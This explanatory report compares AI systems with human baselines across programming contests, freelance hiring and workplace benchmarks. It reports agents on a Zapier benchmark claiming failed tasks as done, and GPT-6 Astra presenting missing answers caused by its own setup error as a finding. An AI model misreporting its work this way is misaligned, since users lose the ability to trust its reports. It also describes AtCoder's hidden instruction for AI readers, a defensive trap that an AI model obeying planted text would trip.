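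AtCoder's AI rules now cover all its regular algorithmic contests and apply to unrated participants too (AtCoder, 2025). Contestants may not use AI to summarise a problem, find a bug or complete a line of code. They may use it to translate the problem statement with a prescribed prompt, and they may use code that AI wrote before the contest began. A contestant who follows the rules may therefore still have a better library of ready-made code than contestants had in 2020.

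Heuristic contests allowed chatbots for longer, but not automated loops that improve a program by repeatedly running it. This distinction stopped working in July 2026. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services had begun to run such loops by themselves after a standard prompt, so a contestant could break the rule without realising it. AtCoder also worried that people could buy an advantage with a more expensive AI subscription. In August it banned AI from short heuristic contests, except for translation and a few code-completion tools, and it plans separate "Human Only" and "With AI" divisions for long ones.

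Codeforces' ban on AI dates from September 2024. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) applies to everyone in rated rounds, including people who take part out of competition, but allows uses such as translating the problem statement. It does not restrict the use of AI for practice outside contests.

It's hard to tell how many people break these rules. After Codeforces removed suspected cheats from its Good Bye 2025 round, one contestant rose 124 places, from 3,141st to 3,017th, and concluded that about 4% of the top 3,000 had used AI (ink65536, *Goodbye 2025*, 2026). That could be too high, because some of the 124 may have cheated in other ways, or too low, because the worst offenders may be the hardest to catch. If 4% of accounts gained 400 points from AI and nobody caught them, honest ratings would fall by about 16 points. Codeforces can prevent this by removing cheats and recalculating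 the results, but only for the cheats it catches.

AtCoder has tried to trap contestants who use AI. *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI* (xhsy20231024, 2026) describes a hidden instruction in an April 2026 problem for any AI to name a variable "votqi" and not to explain why. This would have exposed a contestant who pasted the whole problem into a chatbot and submitted the answer unread, but not one who noticed the odd name or described the problem in their own words.

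In 2024, AtCoder considered AI's overall effect on ratings insignificant but acted because users were unhappy. Hacking contests face the same complaint. *The no-LLM policy*, from LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, explains that the best strategy had become tuning AI agents rather than learning to hack. Even without cheating, a ranking from such a contest would have been a poor measure of human skill.

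### Do freelancers' profiles and ratings still guide hiring?

Freelance marketplaces don't ban AI, and a client usually can't tell how much of a freelancer's work AI did. But researchers can observe whom clients hire. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Each freelancer had won at least one contract in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

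Siddiq and Zhang divided what a client can see into four parts: how freelancers describe themselves, their credentials, their reputation on Upwork and their hourly rate. The analysis then had three steps:

1. For each quarter, a statistical model predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win from these four parts.
2. A method called Shapley values split each prediction among the parts. It averages how much the prediction changes when the model gains one part, over every combination of the others.
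3. The researchers compared the changes after ChatGPT in fields where AI can speed up many tasks, such as translation, with those in fields where it can speed up few, such as audio production.

In the most exposed fields, the combined contribution of descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed fields, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the changes were larger, at 10.1% and 1.8%.

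The four contributions must add up to predicted demand. Demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed fields, so the total had to fall by roughly that much whatever clients thought of profiles. The 7.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that profiles predict hiring 7.8% less accurately. More interestingly, price moved in the opposite direction from everything else.

In a second, more direct test, Siddiq and Zhang split the freelancers into halves by how much their profiles and reputations had helped them before ChatGPT. After its release, demand for the stronger half fell relative to the weaker half, and in the most exposed fields it fell by 6.2% more than in unexposed ones. In the last four quarters the figure was 10.3%. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, though that shift was statistically significant only in the last four quarters. Strong profiles and ratings therefore seem to win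 freelancers less extra work than they used to.

The data have important gaps. Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, so the description and hourly rate in their model may differ from what a client saw in 2021. They could, however, rebuild each freelancer's reputation for each quarter from past contracts. Freelancers who had closed their accounts are missing, and they may have been the worst affected. The data also contain no proposals or cover letters, which often decide who gets a job.

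Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of freelancers' work, so they pay less attention to who does it. The study doesn't measure the quality of the work or who used AI, so it can't show whether those clients are right. Either way, a researcher who buys newly finished jobs to compare with an AI agent's work will probably get some that AI helped produce. A good rating won't help identify the jobs done without AI, because a freelancer may have earned it with AI.

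### Three ways to keep a human baseline

The surest way to know that people worked without AI is to watch them. AtCoder flies its finalists to Tokyo and, according to its user survey *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート*, is considering making onsite contests human-only or limiting AI there much more than online. But few people can take part onsite. Each AtCoder division has only 12 finalists, so an AI evenly matched with them would come first one time in 13, or about 8%, and a single win would not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. OpenAI's system won both divisions, which would happen by luck only once in 169 times.

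Supervision also starts only after the finalists have qualified. They qualified through contests held in 2025, and the series that decided the algorithm division's finalists had no AI ban until October of that year. If anyone used AI to qualify, they may have taken the place of someone who programs better without it.

A paid comparison group lets researchers choose the people and make sure they attempt every task, as Metaculus does with its Pro forecasters. But repeating the comparison is expensive. XBOW gave five professional testers 40 hours each, which would cost $20,000 at $100 an hour, and a developer that releases several models a year may prefer to reuse the old human scores. People on a fixed fee may also try less hard than people competing for a title. Payment doesn't guarantee unaided work either, since the Pros have three days for each question and nobody could watch all ten of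 them for that long.

Records from before ChatGPT are free and contain no chatbot help. But to be compared with them, an AI has to attempt either the old tasks, which it may have seen in training, or new ones, which may be easier or harder. The Forecasting Research Institute has this problem with its superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. Old records also don't cover new kinds of work, such as finding flaws in AI products. Valid reports of those flaws rose 222% in two years on HackerOne, and there is no earlier generation of hunters to compare with.

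All three methods try to measure people without AI, which is the right baseline for a claim that AI has overtaken human ability. A client choosing between an agent and a freelancer needs a different baseline, because the freelancer will use her usual tools, including AI. AtCoder's planned divisions could provide both baselines if an AI entrant attempted the same problem alone. Suppose the best unaided person scored 60, the AI scored 80 and the best person with AI scored 95. The AI would have beaten the unaided people, but a person would still have added 15 points to the AI's score. If the person with AI also scored 80, there would be little reason to pay for both.

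Such a comparison would be fair only if the people and the AI entrant had similar models and budgets. AtCoder is considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would at least give contestants equal access to AI. An AI entrant could then run under the same limit.

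## Does success on a platform mean that an AI can do ordinary work?

Success on a platform doesn't by itself mean that an AI can do ordinary work. In 2026, OpenAI's system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Months later, newer models still couldn't do everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, to the standard it expects of its employees, and the best agent passed only 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. AI can solve a problem that defeats all 12 finalists and still fail to design a clear chart. Contestants get everything they need in the problem statement and lose little from a wrong attempt, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is and then get it right nearly every time.

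### What a job adds to a contest problem

Suppose a manager tells an employee that the monthly sales report looks wrong. The employee has to find out which of several spreadsheets the report uses and ask a colleague why one figure changed in March. Halfway through, she learns that the finance director now wants weekly figures. If her corrected report misleads a customer, she has to put that right too. None of this is as hard as an AtCoder final, but a mistake at any step can spoil the result, and there is no grading software to detect it.

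Researchers have started to simulate such conditions. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days, with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 completed less than 20%.

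Responsibility for errors is harder to simulate, but one benchmark gives some idea of the problem by measuring how often agents report failed tasks as done. The automation company Zapier tests whether agents can complete whole workflows across several business applications. According to its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a Claude Opus model reported the task as done in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. These models are now old, and newer ones may report their failures more accurately.

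Even a fairly good agent takes a lot of work to use if it falsely reports success. If an agent completes 70 of 100 jobs and also reports success on 80% of the other 30, its user receives 94 reports of finished work and has to check them all to find the 24 that are false. In a programming contest, the grading software does this checking for the entrant.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result. The AI failed every task. In one, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Atlas had to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites. It moved some of the text to the first site but mishandled the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of completing the whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50%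 chance by mid-2028.

A larger test in October, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

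In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been unusable.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A contest program that failed on a fifth of its inputs would have been rejected within minutes. This experiment ran to the end and produced results, so only someone who wondered why so many answers were missing would have found the mistake.

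An AI can score 65% and still complete very few tasks, so the score doesn't show how close it is to doing the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in only about 1% of attempts. At 90% per requirement, it will meet all ten in 35% of attempts, and at 97%, in 74%. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, but the example shows how the average score can rise a long way before a model finishes many tasks, and how the number it finishes can then rise quickly.

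In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. None met the employee standard.

That result partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If tasks are dropped once AI can do them, models will keep failing the ones that remain. The rules were also harsher than those a new employee would face in their first week, when a colleague would normally comment on a draft. Still, the models failed at work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, so there is a real gap between succeeding in contests and doing this kind of job.

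### GDPval and other benchmarks of paid work

Eleven tasks at one organisation can't represent the whole economy. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is meant to cover much more of it, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review examined GDPval alongside the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

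| Benchmark | Average time for a professional | Information supplied | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than the task needs | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | 4% |

In the same month, AI did 74%, 30% or 4% of a set of professional tasks as well as required, depending on the benchmark. The length of the tasks doesn't explain the differences, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score. APEX-Agents used AI models to help make its tasks harder and hid the relevant documents among files about other clients. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of requests for designs, videos and 3D models, which AI handled much worse than text. The grading also differs, since GDPval's 74% counts ties with the professional as well as wins, while an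 AI judge checks APEX-Agents answers against a list of facts.

In one GDPval task, the AI has to prepare a price quotation on behalf of a medical equipment manufacturer. It receives the customer's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. A real account manager might also need to know that the customer pays late, or that head office has just changed its policy on discounts. Brand and Burnham point out that none of the three benchmarks includes this wider business context or lets the AI ask questions or respond to comments. About 5% of GDPval tasks also require work set at a time that has since passed, such as an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

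Brand and Burnham still expect models that score higher on these benchmarks to be more useful in practice. But contest problems are even more self-contained than the benchmark tasks, so a contest win is unlikely to be better evidence about office work than the 74% result on GDPval was.

### Best performance and dependable performance

Even when an AI has all the information it needs, an employer cares how often it gets things right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four near-identical versions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

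The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets $c$ of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model gets five of six attempts right, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is correct is 100%. One mistake in six therefore doesn't change the model's score for best performance, but it cuts the score for dependable performance by two-thirds. The score for the group is the product of the results for the four versions.

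The table's last column shows what each model's 16-answer score would have been if its errors had fallen at random across questions and attempts.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 | All 16 if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

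The models are more dependable than their error rates alone would suggest, because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only on some attempts. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer could fix many of the errors on questions it sometimes gets right, but none on those it always gets wrong.

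These figures understate how well the models would do on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. On one version from each group, individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed the questions that people found hard. The best 12 models each scored slightly higher than that on a single try, although they answered all four versions.

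The models and people tended to make mistakes on different types of question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and counting objects was one of their weakest areas but one of the easiest for people. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. A manager who checks an AI's work where a person would probably make mistakes may therefore miss many of its errors.

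A programming contest mostly measures a system's best performance. If a system has a 90% chance of solving any given task in one attempt, and the contest allows a second attempt with little penalty, it will solve 99% of the tasks. An employer who gives the same system ten tasks and uses the results unchecked will find all ten correct only 35% of the time. Bug bounties also favour best performance, since hunters can earn far more from one good report than they lose on a bad one. Forecasting tournaments are an exception because every forecast counts towards the score.

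### Do higher scores predict more useful work?

Direct evidence about contests is hard to find, because researchers have mostly tested whether benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores, which they do. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work. Among the 96 model configurations scored on every benchmark, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The four paid-work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

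Much of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' general ability. He also found that several separate abilities predicted the economic scores slightly better than one general ability did, so the benchmarks aren't entirely interchangeable.

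*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports a somewhat weaker link. Scores on its occupation-specific tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. The comparison covered ten models, according to Zhu. With so few models, a single correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

High correlations across old and new models also don't help much in choosing between the best ones. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth on Humanity's First Exam, but it has the best score on the Remote Labor Index and did best in the simulated workdays.

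The closest thing to a test of real usefulness was unplanned. During the 19-day export-control ban on Claude Fable 5, most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who switched and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. She used GitHub data to measure the share of each group's proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days.

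Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2). Developers who upgraded completed 2.4% more changes per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9% to 10.2%.

These results are weaker evidence against the better models than Hua's title suggests. In a sample of 2,019 proposed changes, the people who proposed them had accepted 95% themselves, so acceptance is weak evidence that anyone else thought the code was good. Before the upgrades, about 94.5% of changes were accepted, so the rate could rise by at most 5.5 percentage points. After Fable 5 returned, its former users named it in only 27% of their changes. A better model might also have let them attempt harder changes or spend less time on each one, and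 neither would have shown up in the counts. The study makes a large increase in the number of finished changes unlikely, but it can't rule out a gain of 10%, which would be worth a lot to a software company.

### Why a contest win may still be an early sign

People who take contest wins more seriously can point to programming. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025. A month later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was still dismissing AI agents as "slop" that would take another decade to work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that two months after that, having tried newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The contest results had already shown a change that someone judging AI by its everyday usefulness in October would have missed.

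One explanation is that the models could already reason well enough but lacked the tools to apply that ability to large existing programs. Another is that the models improved during those months, in which case the contest win was a sign of rapid progress rather than of unused ability. Karpathy is also only one programmer, and his experience may not be typical. But under either explanation, the contest gave an earlier warning than everyday use did.

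The same could now be happening in office work, where difficulty with ordinary software has held agents back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, with tasks taking about 40 minutes each. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. If poor tools are the main obstacle, an old model with new tools should do much better on tasks like Epoch AI's. If the obstacle is judgement, as with the missing answers in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, better tools will help less and the models will have to improve.

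In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He adds that most jobs involve much more than using a computer, so even a model that fully met his description couldn't simply take one over.

An AI can still be useful without taking over a whole job. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) argues that benchmarks such as GDPval grade a model's output in isolation, though much of the model's economic value comes from what it and a person produce together. A programmer who knows what her company needs can turn one part of the work into an exact problem with tests, much as a contest organiser does, and give that part to an AI. The ability that wins contests is then directly useful to her, though she still has to supply the context and take responsibility for the result.
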